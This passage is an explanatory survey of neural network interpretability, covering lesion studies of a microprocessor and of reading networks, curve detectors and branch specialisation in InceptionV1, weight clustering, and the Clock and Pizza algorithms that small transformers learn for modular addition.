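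Brain recordings often average the activity of many cells, so Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within five regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, and the strength of the signal varied with frequency roughly as it does in brains, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. However, it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it suggested communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

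Jonas and Kording applied dimensionality reduction, which describes many changing quantities as mixtures of a few, to the activity of all 3,510 transistors. If X is the table of that activity over 100,000 time steps, the method finds two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, such that X ≈ WH. These tables describe six underlying signals and how strongly each transistor follows them. They chose six because that number gave the most interpretable result, and compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six matched opposite phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

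Those matches were real, but the clock synchronizes the chip's parts whatever the program is doing, so finding it explains very little about how the chip processes instructions. Also, nobody could have named the matches so confidently without the list of known signals.

Grouping transistors by their wiring gave more useful results. In a region containing three registers, one group held the transistors that store the chip's state, two others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled traffic between the registers and a shared data line. These groups are reasonable candidates for modules, though identifying their functions required someone who already understood the chip. Jonas and Kording thought even this fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

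### Why neuropsychologists trust double dissociations

If disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have valued this pattern since Hans-Lukas Teuber described it in 1955, because it helps rule out the possibility that one task is just harder than the other. If brain damage impairs a patient's reading of rare words but not common ones, rare words may simply be harder. That explanation can't easily account for a second patient with the opposite problem.

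*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives an example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Another patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. KF's case should have been impossible under that theory, and it shifted support towards theories with a separate route into long-term memory.

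Some apparent double dissociations come from different amounts of damage to a single system. For example, performance on task 1 might survive mild damage and then collapse, while performance on task 2 declines steadily as damage increases.

| Patient | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| B, severe damage | 10 | 30 |

In these invented scores, patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2 and patient B does the reverse, but explaining this doesn't require two modules. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice proposed comparing the patients with each other on each task instead. A must do better than B on task 1, and B must do better than A on task 2. These scores fail the test because A does better than B on both tasks. As long as losing more of a shared resource never improves performance, damage to that resource alone can't produce scores that pass.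 Researchers who ablate networks can apply the same test.

### Plaut's network without separate modules

Even a crossover doesn't show that each task has its own module. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports the effects of damaging a small network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Plaut and Shallice had built the network earlier and trained it on 40 words, with 32 units for letters and 98 for features of meaning. One set of connections led from the letters through ten intermediate units to a rough version of the meaning. Another ran in a loop between the meaning units and ten "clean-up" units, which gradually corrected the rough version.

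Both sets of connections processed every word, but abstract words depended more than concrete ones on getting a good rough version of their meaning from the letters. Concrete words had more features of meaning, and these features tended to occur together, so the clean-up loop could use some of them to restore the rest.

Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units severely impaired the network's reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Real patients show both patterns. The patient CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete words, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words. The network had no separate module for either kind of word, although by the usual reasoning these results imply one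 for each.

### Replies in defence of the inference

Davies argues that the simulations refute a rule that careful neuropsychologists never followed, namely that a double dissociation proves there are separate modules. They infer modules as the best available explanation of the pattern. Plaut's network added a rival explanation, and researchers must now weigh the two against all the evidence. This is a fair account of scientific reasoning, but it makes a double dissociation by itself only weak evidence for modules in artificial networks, because unequal reliance on shared parts is common there.

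Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks the dispute with Plaut is largely about the word "module". The two damaged sites contributed differently to the two kinds of word, so the double dissociation revealed a real difference between parts. But this supports only a weaker form of the inference. One part produced a rough version and the other cleaned it up, so labelling them "abstract words" and "concrete words" would be misleading in much the same way as labelling a transistor "Donkey Kong".

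A simpler network makes even the weaker form doubtful. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) connected letters directly to meanings, with no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed 10% to 80% of connections at random. Damage to the letter-to-meaning connections usually harmed abstract words more. But at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the reverse, so random damage to one set of connections produced both halves of a double dissociation.

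Such reversals may be little more than chance. Among 100 random lesions, a few are likely to produce the unusual pattern, and Malharin and colleagues required only one example of each deficit. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett explain apparent double dissociations in their own single-route network as the expected tails of a bell curve. The problem is worse for neuropsychology than for network research, because neuropsychologists often study single, striking patients, while network researchers can repeat a lesion hundreds of times and report the whole distribution.

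Bullinaria had warned that small networks exaggerate these effects. A unit's input is a sum of positive and negative contributions, and if there are only a few, losing one can change the output a lot. In his simulations, many single contributions were larger than the total they fed into when the network had 30 intermediate units, but very few were when it had 100. In larger networks, the apparent double dissociations that he and Chater had studied became single dissociations, in which items that followed a rule survived damage better than exceptions. This objection may also apply to Malharin and colleagues' network, since each word activates at most four letter units.

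But using a larger network doesn't remove every counterexample. Bullinaria himself found that a network without modules could produce a strong double dissociation between common exceptions and rare rule-following items, because frequency, like regularity, protects an item from damage.

The effects of damaging a network can depend as much on the kind of damage and the training examples as on the network's structure. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, repeated an experiment on a network that named animals and man-made objects. With one training set, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights harmed animals more. With the training set from an earlier study of the same model, cutting connections harmed man-made objects more. The difference came from statistical properties of the examples, such as how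 many features each category had and how often those features occurred together. A researcher who had seen only one of these results could easily have attributed it to the network's organisation.

Damage can still be informative. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) expected it to remain useful for networks whose modules have blurred boundaries. Chater rejects double dissociation as a general principle but allows that even a single dissociation can count against a particular theory. For example, some patients read familiar words well but cannot read invented ones, a pattern that some network models of reading have difficulty reproducing. Damage is most useful in cases like this, where competing theories have already made different predictions.

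### How far a chip resembles a trained network

The chip reuses its parts to an extreme degree because engineers designed it to run any program, so a part devoted to Donkey Kong would make no sense. Training, by contrast, shapes a network's weights to suit its tasks, and some parts may come to specialise. Malharin and colleagues saw this on a small scale when damage to the connections among their meaning units harmed concrete words more in almost every case, although nobody had assigned those connections to concrete words. So the chip's lack of game-specific transistors is not evidence that a language model lacks specialised units, such as the language units that researchers have looked for by ablation.

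How closely a neural network resembles the chip may depend on the size of the network parts being compared. In Li and Subramani's comparison, circuits built from attention heads and whole layers were almost as general-purpose as transistors, unlike circuits built from single neurons.

The chip also differs from a trained network in redundancy. On the chip, 1,560 transistors, or about 44%, were each essential to all three games, whereas backup components in a trained network can hide the effect of an ablation. The chip experiment mainly shows the risk of labels that are too specific, but researchers who study networks also have to worry about parts their tests miss.

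The warning about labels does apply to neural networks, because a benchmark can mislead in the same way as a game. For example, units that seem to do arithmetic may only process digits. Researchers can test this by changing one feature of the prompts at a time. Jonas and Kording wanted similar control over the exact code the processor ran.

### Whether circuit analysis would have done better

The chip would have been a promising subject for a circuit-by-circuit explanation, though Jonas and Kording didn't attempt one. Its parts are simple switches, its wiring is known exactly, and a researcher can set any switch in simulation. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made a similar point about radios in 2002. In Brown's retelling, an engineer traces the components and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and notes which radios buzz.

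A circuit explanation has to state what the parts compute as well as how they are connected. Jonas and Kording had a wiring diagram of the processor that reproduced all three games, so it was excellent by the usual measure of faithfulness, but it didn't identify any part as an adder. To do that, a researcher would need knowledge that the diagram doesn't supply.

She would have to know that high and low voltages stand for 1 and 0, and that a row of wires can represent a binary number. She would also need to isolate a region and decide which of its wires are inputs and outputs. Then she could try every combination of inputs and compare the results with the rules of addition. Jonas and Kording think this might work, but the search depends on already having the idea of an adder. The chip contains more than six million pairs of transistors, and far more groups large enough to form an adder, so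 checking them all without a hypothesis is hopeless.

A correct account of the adder would let a researcher predict which sums go wrong after a given fault, in games she had never run. It wouldn't explain why Space Invaders draws aliens. To explain that, she would need to understand the instruction decoder, the registers and the game's program, and how they work together.

Unlike a microprocessor's signals, a trained network's activations are not limited to 1 and 0, and what they represent may be spread over many units. This makes the network harder to explain, because researchers have to discover how it encodes information as well as how its circuits work, and those circuits may not contain a textbook component they would recognise, such as an adder.

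## Image classifiers studied as circuits, branches and clusters

InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. Researchers can't confirm what functions it contains by consulting its design, as engineers can with an adder in a microprocessor, because training produced those functions. Over several years, researchers looked for both small and large structures in this network and similar ones, so their results can be compared fairly directly.

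InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron applies one small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The neuron therefore responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. Training rewarded only correct category labels, so any simpler patterns its neurons detect are by-products.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b. Each one seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. The researchers noticed that people who argue about whether a neuron "detects curves" may have different claims in mind, so they separated four of them:

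- Curves activate the neuron, rather than something that often appears alongside curves.
- It responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- It has no second, unrelated function.
- The ten neurons together cover every orientation.

To test the claim about causes, they adjusted the pixels of an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The result was always an image of curves, even when they also optimized for variety. But images made this way are extreme, and a neuron might behave differently on ordinary photographs.

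Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 photographs by hand for one of the neurons, without seeing how strongly each had activated it. Strong activations were very rare, but nearly always came from curves. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the curves in the dataset seemed to activate it weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves in photographs.

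They then weighted each activation level a by how often it occurred, giving a × p(a), the level's contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that output. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Even so, the evidence that the neuron has no second function is weaker than the evidence that curves activate it.

Simple computer-drawn curves raised this neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. This helped to rule out that the neuron was a clock detector, although many of the photographs that activated it most were of clocks. Changes in the drawings' orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, which nobody would predict from the label "curve detector".

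When the researchers rotated photographs of curves, one neuron's activation fell as the next one's rose. The ten neurons didn't cover the full circle evenly, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers explained these gaps partly by "double curve" neurons that respond to two different orientations.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

These tests show what activates the neurons. To find out how they work, the researchers looked at their connections to the previous layer. A neuron in mixed3b computes

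a = max(0, b + Σ w·x),

where each x is the output of an earlier neuron at one nearby position, w is the weight on that output and b is a constant. The filters that feed the curve detectors cover five positions by five, so the connection between an earlier neuron and a curve detector is a 5 × 5 grid of weights.

The previous layer already contains cruder curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that when a crude detector and a full one have the same orientation, the grid of weights linking them has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve. The full detector thus adds up evidence for small pieces of curve running in the right direction at each point along an arc. When the crude detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so curves with that orientation reduce the total. The whole pattern of weights rotates from one curve detector to the next.

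This account slightly simplifies the network. In InceptionV1 the connection passes through a smaller set of intermediate neurons, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the step between them that turns negative values into zero. They also didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

Their strictest check was to build the mechanism themselves. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of an artificial version by hand. Simple edge detectors feed line detectors, which feed crude curve detectors and then full ones. The artificial version has around 50,000 parameters, but most of them repeat the same pattern at different angles, so there is about 50 times less to understand.

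The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations. They were less robust to variations in colour and texture, which some of the unexplained weights may handle in the real network. The rebuilt circuit is still better evidence than most ablation tests, because a researcher can keep the right parts of a network running without knowing what they compute, but needs a fairly good idea of the algorithm to write working weights from scratch.

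Cammarata and his colleagues expected to understand the curve neurons in a week but spent months on them, and these ten neurons are only about 2% of the 480 in their layer. They stressed, however, that the basic function of a group of neurons is usually obvious much sooner. Later researchers have tried to automate the search for circuits. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) reports a method that extracts circuits with a causal effect on a classifier's output. Editing those circuits could defend large models against adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes.

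### Curve detectors that single neurons had hidden

The gaps in the range of orientations turned out to be a limitation of studying neurons one at a time. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the network with sparse autoencoders. If x is the list of activations at one position in the image, such a tool finds

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where each d is the fixed direction of one learned feature, each f is how active that feature is, and most of the f values are zero. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations for which no single neuron existed.

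One of the double curve neurons split mainly into three features: two that each responded to one orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error by the autoencoder. Training the autoencoder with a stronger penalty on active features weakened the double feature and strengthened the two single ones, which supports that suspicion. The most likely explanation is superposition, with the network sharing neurons between curves that could have had their own.

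So the original account described ten neurons well but didn't fully explain how the layer represents curves. Gorton presents the new findings as an early report based on selected examples, and doesn't try to show systematically that the examples are typical. The findings still fit Olah and colleagues' own position that features are directions.

### Brain regions in a branched network

*Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) came from the group that studied curves. It compares most of the group's earlier work to studying tiny veins, and asks whether a network might also have larger structures, something like a heart or a brain region.

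Researchers have studied branches, which are parallel sequences of layers that can't exchange information until they rejoin. The best-known example is in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, whose designers split its first two layers into halves so that they could train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, detectors for black-and-white stripes and edges formed in one half, and detectors for broad patches of colour formed in the other.

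InceptionV1 has nine blocks with four branches each. In most blocks, the smallest branch uses 5 × 5 filters, and Voss and colleagues found that this branch was often highly specialised. In the layer mixed3a, it has only 32 of the 256 neurons, but these include all nine that distinguish black-and-white from colour. In the next layer, mixed3b, it has only 96 of the 480 neurons, but these include all 30 related to curves, such as circle and spiral detectors.

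If neurons of each type were scattered at random, about one of the nine colour neurons and six of the 30 curve neurons would fall in these branches. The chance that all nine would do so is the chance that the first falls in the branch, times the chance that the second takes one of the remaining places, and so on:

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 400 million. For the curve neurons it is

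(96/480) × (95/479) × … × (67/451) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²³.

Voss and colleagues give looser limits, of less than one in 10⁸ and less than one in 10²⁰.

The calculation has two weaknesses. The researchers noticed the pattern before they calculated its probability, and they might equally have noticed many others. This hardly matters here, because even if a thousand equally striking patterns had been possible, the odds of the colour result would still have been only a few in a million. The more serious weakness is that the neurons are not independent. Ten of the curve neurons are rotated versions of one another, and if they all depend on the same earlier neurons, whatever puts one of them in a branch will probably put the others there too. The calculation therefore rules out random scattering but does not show what caused the grouping.

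Filter size is one possible cause. A curve spreads over a fairly wide area, so a 5 × 5 filter may be better at detecting it than the 3 × 3 and 1 × 1 filters in neighbouring branches. Gorton relied on similar reasoning and searched only the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, so we can't tell from the newly found curve features whether the layer's other branches contain more.

Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent and contain fairly similar features at the same scale. If filter size were the whole explanation, the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3a should contain curve neurons and the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b colour neurons, but neither does. So filter size alone doesn't determine what a branch does, though it could still play a part. AlexNet gives clearer evidence, because the two halves of its first layer have filters of the same size. The same split appeared each time the researchers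 retrained AlexNet, in other designs with two branches in the first few layers, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

To explain why the same specialisation recurs, Voss and colleagues proposed that branches reveal a division that ordinary networks already have. They tested this on versions of InceptionV1 whose first two layers have no branches. They applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between those layers to find the main patterns of connection between neurons. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse.

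That suggested that if a network had four branches in its first layer, they would divide by level of detail as well as by colour. The researchers built a small network with four branches, and it divided roughly as predicted, with one branch for fine black-and-white detail, one for medium detail mostly in black and white, one for medium detail in colour and one for coarse colour. An account of large structure had correctly predicted a new result, though in only one network.

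Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists who commented on the article, found it striking that the specialisation arose without specific instructions. Many of their colleagues would expect each area of the brain's cortex to require its own developmental mechanism. Voss and colleagues were more cautious about the parallel with the brain, since none of them was an expert in neuroscience.

### Clusters found from the wiring alone

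Most networks have no branches to examine. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons using only the learned weights and no images. They treated each neuron as a point and joined neurons in adjacent layers by a line whose strength was the absolute value of the weight between them. For convolutional networks, they summed the absolute values of all the weights in the grid linking two neurons.

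They judged a division into k groups, X₁ to Xₖ, by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the lines that leave group i. vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the lines at each of the group's neurons, added up over all its neurons, so a line inside the group counts twice, once at each end. A low n-cut means that the groups are strongly connected inside and weakly connected to each other. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it.

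A hypothetical network has neurons A and C in one layer and B and D in the next. The connections from A to B and from C to D each have strength 4, and the connection from A to D has strength 2.

| Division | First group | Second group | n-cut | n-cut ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 2/10 | 2/10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| {A, D} and {B, C} | 8/12 | 8/8 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

The first division is much better, because only about a fifth of the connection strength leaves each group.

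Finding the best division of a large network would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method, to find a good division into 12 groups. Any uneven set of weights will form clusters to some extent, so for comparison they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled network, repeating this 50 or 100 times.

Each of the six large classifiers tested was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, but the differences were small.

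| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (average) | Share leaving a group, trained | Share leaving a group, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, has by far the cleanest clusters of the three, but its shuffled versions are almost as clean, so most of the separation comes from the branches its designers built in. Training contributed more to the separation in VGG-16, which has no branches, but nearly two thirds of the average cluster's connection strength still links it to other clusters.

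Some smaller networks were less clusterable than their shuffled versions. VGG networks trained on small images without any measures to simplify their weights had an average n-cut of 8.189, compared with 3.819 when shuffled. The researchers got clusterable networks of this type only with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and pruning, which removes weak connections. Clusters are common in trained networks, but they depend on how the network was trained.

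The clusters seem to come from learning something. When Filan and colleagues trained simple networks on random images with random labels, networks that memorised all the labels were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but networks that couldn't learn the labels were not.

Another experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. In one version both digits were the same, and the network had to name that digit. In the other the digits could differ, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it would benefit from processing each half of the image separately. After pruning, the adding networks had an average n-cut of 8.460, against 9.181 for their shuffled versions. The gap was much smaller for the naming networks, 8.923 against 9.036.

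In a further test, networks trained on a mixture of digits and simple line patterns were less clusterable than networks trained on one of these alone and more clusterable than networks trained on the other. This counts against the most natural explanation of clusters, that different regions handle different kinds of image, because the mixed networks should then have been the most clusterable. Clusters may reflect separate steps in a computation more than separate kinds of input, although the researchers doubted how far this result would generalise because the line patterns were so artificial.

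### Testing whether the clusters do anything

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether such clusters have functions. They began with an ideal modular network, in which every sub-task is necessary, only one group of neurons performs it, and that group does nothing else. Disabling a group should harm performance, a property they called importance. The neurons in a group should also respond to related features of the input, which they called coherence.

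They split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They measured a group's importance by disabling it, and its coherence partly by checking whether a single generated image could activate its neurons together. They ran these tests on clusters found from the weights and on clusters of neurons whose activations rose and fell together.

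More clusters were unusually important than chance would predict, but clusters were not always more important on average than random groups. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose disabling any random group lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. If three of ten clusters each lower it by four points when disabled, and the other seven each lower it by one, then more clusters than expected are unusually important, but the average loss is only 1.9 points.

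Clusters were reliably more coherent than random groups, but not with respect to the categories that the network assigns to images, such as breeds of dog. Instead, the neurons in a cluster tended to share some feature of the input. This fits what the branches contained, since colour and curvature are useful for recognising many objects.

Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to find groups that deserve a closer look. This is reasonable, because a group can pass both tests without being a module in the ideal sense. Importance doesn't show that no other group performs the same function, and coherence doesn't show what the function is.

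### Separate functions without separate wiring

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber instead started from a function and looked for the part of the network responsible. They froze the weights of a trained network and multiplied each one by a switch, either 0 or 1. They then trained only the switches, so that the network performed one chosen sub-task while keeping as few weights as possible. The trained switches form a mask, and comparing the masks for two sub-tasks shows which weights the sub-tasks share.

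They found that networks often used different weights for different functions, but also tended to learn the same function twice when it was needed in two places. For example, a network may learn a separate addition routine for each pair of inputs, where a programmer would write one and reuse it. In image classifiers, they found that individual categories relied heavily on their own weights. Clustering by connection strength could easily miss this, because weights that serve one category may connect neurons that serve many.

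Later studies of categories give more mixed results. Andrade (2025) pruned a classifier separately for each category to obtain a circuit for each. On a measure of how well a circuit can replace the full network, these circuits kept an average of 90.9% of the network's accuracy. Andrade describes the arrangement as semi-modular, with considerable sharing between circuits. A related study, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, reports that two categories' circuits might share less than 1% of their connections or more than 99%. Whether a classifier looks modular can therefore depend on which two categories are compared.

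Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained one network to recognise both faces and objects (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, 2022). The network developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nobody had divided it into parts. Disabling the filters that mattered most for faces harmed face recognition more than object recognition, and disabling those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. Other categories separated to varying degrees.

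This is a double dissociation and, as with the damaged reading networks, unequal reliance on shared parts can produce the same pattern. But the researchers chose the filters by how much they mattered to each task rather than removing connections at random, and a network trained only on objects did poorly on faces. It is therefore plausible that the two tasks need different features and so benefit from separate parts.

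Béna and Goodman's experiments help to explain when this happens. Only extreme separation in the wiring led to separation in function, and parts of a network specialised only if the features of its environment could be meaningfully separated. They specialised more readily when the network had limited resources. Faces and everyday objects may be easier to separate in this way than two breeds of dog. Where the features can't be separated, two weakly connected clusters may each learn to do both tasks, and the n-cut would not show this.

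### What each account could predict

Someone who understands the curve circuit can say how a neuron will respond to a new drawing, which weights to change to rotate its preferred angle, and roughly what weights would produce a working substitute. No branch or cluster supports such predictions. But a researcher could know all this about ten neurons without learning that every curve-related neuron in the layer lies in the same branch, or that colour neurons are grouped in the previous layer.

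The branch account supplied those facts and correctly predicted how a network with four branches would divide. It also depended on earlier work, because counting the 30 curve-related neurons required first examining the neurons one by one. Voss and colleagues had no full catalogue of mixed4a, so they could not give a comparable figure for its 5 × 5 branch, which appears to specialise in three-dimensional shapes.

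Clustering requires no catalogue of neurons, so Filan and colleagues could apply it to whole networks that nobody had studied neuron by neuron. But the clusters come without names, and superposition makes naming them risky. In a later layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the information about cars across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. A cluster of those neurons would look like a dog module, and a researcher who disabled it and tested only dogs would miss that it also carried information about cars.

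The same gap affects the curve branch, since Voss and colleagues inferred its function from what its neurons respond to. A direct test would disable the branch's 96 neurons and, for comparison, random sets of 96 others from the same layer, then check whether the branch matters more for categories that people can recognise by their curved outlines.

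## Small networks explained in full

The ten curve detectors are a tiny part of InceptionV1, so even a perfect account of them covers very little of the network. Researchers can cover a much larger share by choosing a network so small, and a task so narrow, that one circuit does nearly all the computation. The best-known case is a transformer that adds numbers modulo a prime, which means it gives the remainder after the sum is divided by the prime.

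In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. There are only 12,769 possible input pairs. The network trained on 30% of them and was tested on the rest.

### Addition as rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds them by adding their angles. Let p be the prime and k a whole number called the frequency. Successive numbers are k/p of a full turn apart, so a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. To add a and b, the network goes through four steps.

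1. Its first set of weights, the embedding, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Its attention heads and neurons combine these values according to two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Its output weights give every possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
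   A cosine is never greater than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when c is the correct remainder.
4. It does all this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, consecutive numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give 0.62 for the cosine of the sum and 0.78 for its sine. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the position of 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

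| Answer c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding a second frequency widens the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113, where the closest wrong answers at any single frequency score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

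### How closely the account fits

The researchers first used a Fourier transform to break the weights down into waves of different frequencies. The embedding contained only six frequencies of substantial size, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of the total size left over.

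Most neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. When the researchers grouped these neurons by frequency, each group affected the output only at its own frequency. The groups resemble modules somewhat, but a localiser would have trouble finding them, because they all serve the same task and the network has no second task to contrast it with.

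Ablation also supported the account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the network's loss (a measure of error), while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

In the most direct test, the researchers replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency. This formula explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c. The replacement also cut the loss on unseen sums from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. So the formula contains what the network needs for the task and leaves out some noise that the network adds.

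The account also explained grokking, although nobody had used grokking to develop it. Networks trained on this task master their training sums early but fail on new ones for thousands of passes through the data, then improve abruptly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the circuit had started to form after about 1,400 passes. The network improved on new sums only after about 9,400, as it shed what it had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a later theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and training that penalises large weights favours the more efficient of the two. The theory correctly predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalise.

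This analysis took a lot of manual work on one small network, and its mathematics doesn't transfer directly to other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to related mathematical operations and notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

Another network can give the same answers using a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59. Some networks used the method above, and others used one that nobody had described before. The researchers named the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

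The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the midpoint of 3 and 5 is at 205.7° and the midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 25.7°, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 51.4°, the position of 1, which is the correct answer to both sums.

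The Pizza suits a network whose neurons turn negative values into zero, because it needs only absolute values, and two such neurons can produce an absolute value. Absolute values are enough to double an angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention can do.

The two methods give different scores, even when they agree on the answer. The Clock's score for the correct answer doesn't depend on which pair produced it. The Pizza's score is

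|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)),

where the extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Four pairs that sum to 1 modulo 7 show the difference.

| Pair | Clock's score for the answer 1 | Pizza's score for the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A Pizza network should therefore have trouble with numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues checked this in a network whose attention they had held constant. When they kept only one of the network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

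A researcher who had only the Clock in mind could have taken the 75% for a decent fit with some noise, and would have been wrong about how the network adds. Comparing the Clock with a rival formula that made different predictions settled the question.

Small changes in design determined which algorithm a network learned. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so. Many networks learned neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Some placed them along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later study. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), a separate study of modular addition, also found the Pizza.

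These results count against a strong form of universality, the claim by Olah and colleagues that similar circuits form in different networks. A researcher can't assume that an explanation of one network holds for another that behaves identically. The results don't show that one network can have two equally good explanations, since researchers can tell the Clock and the Pizza apart by examining a network's internals.

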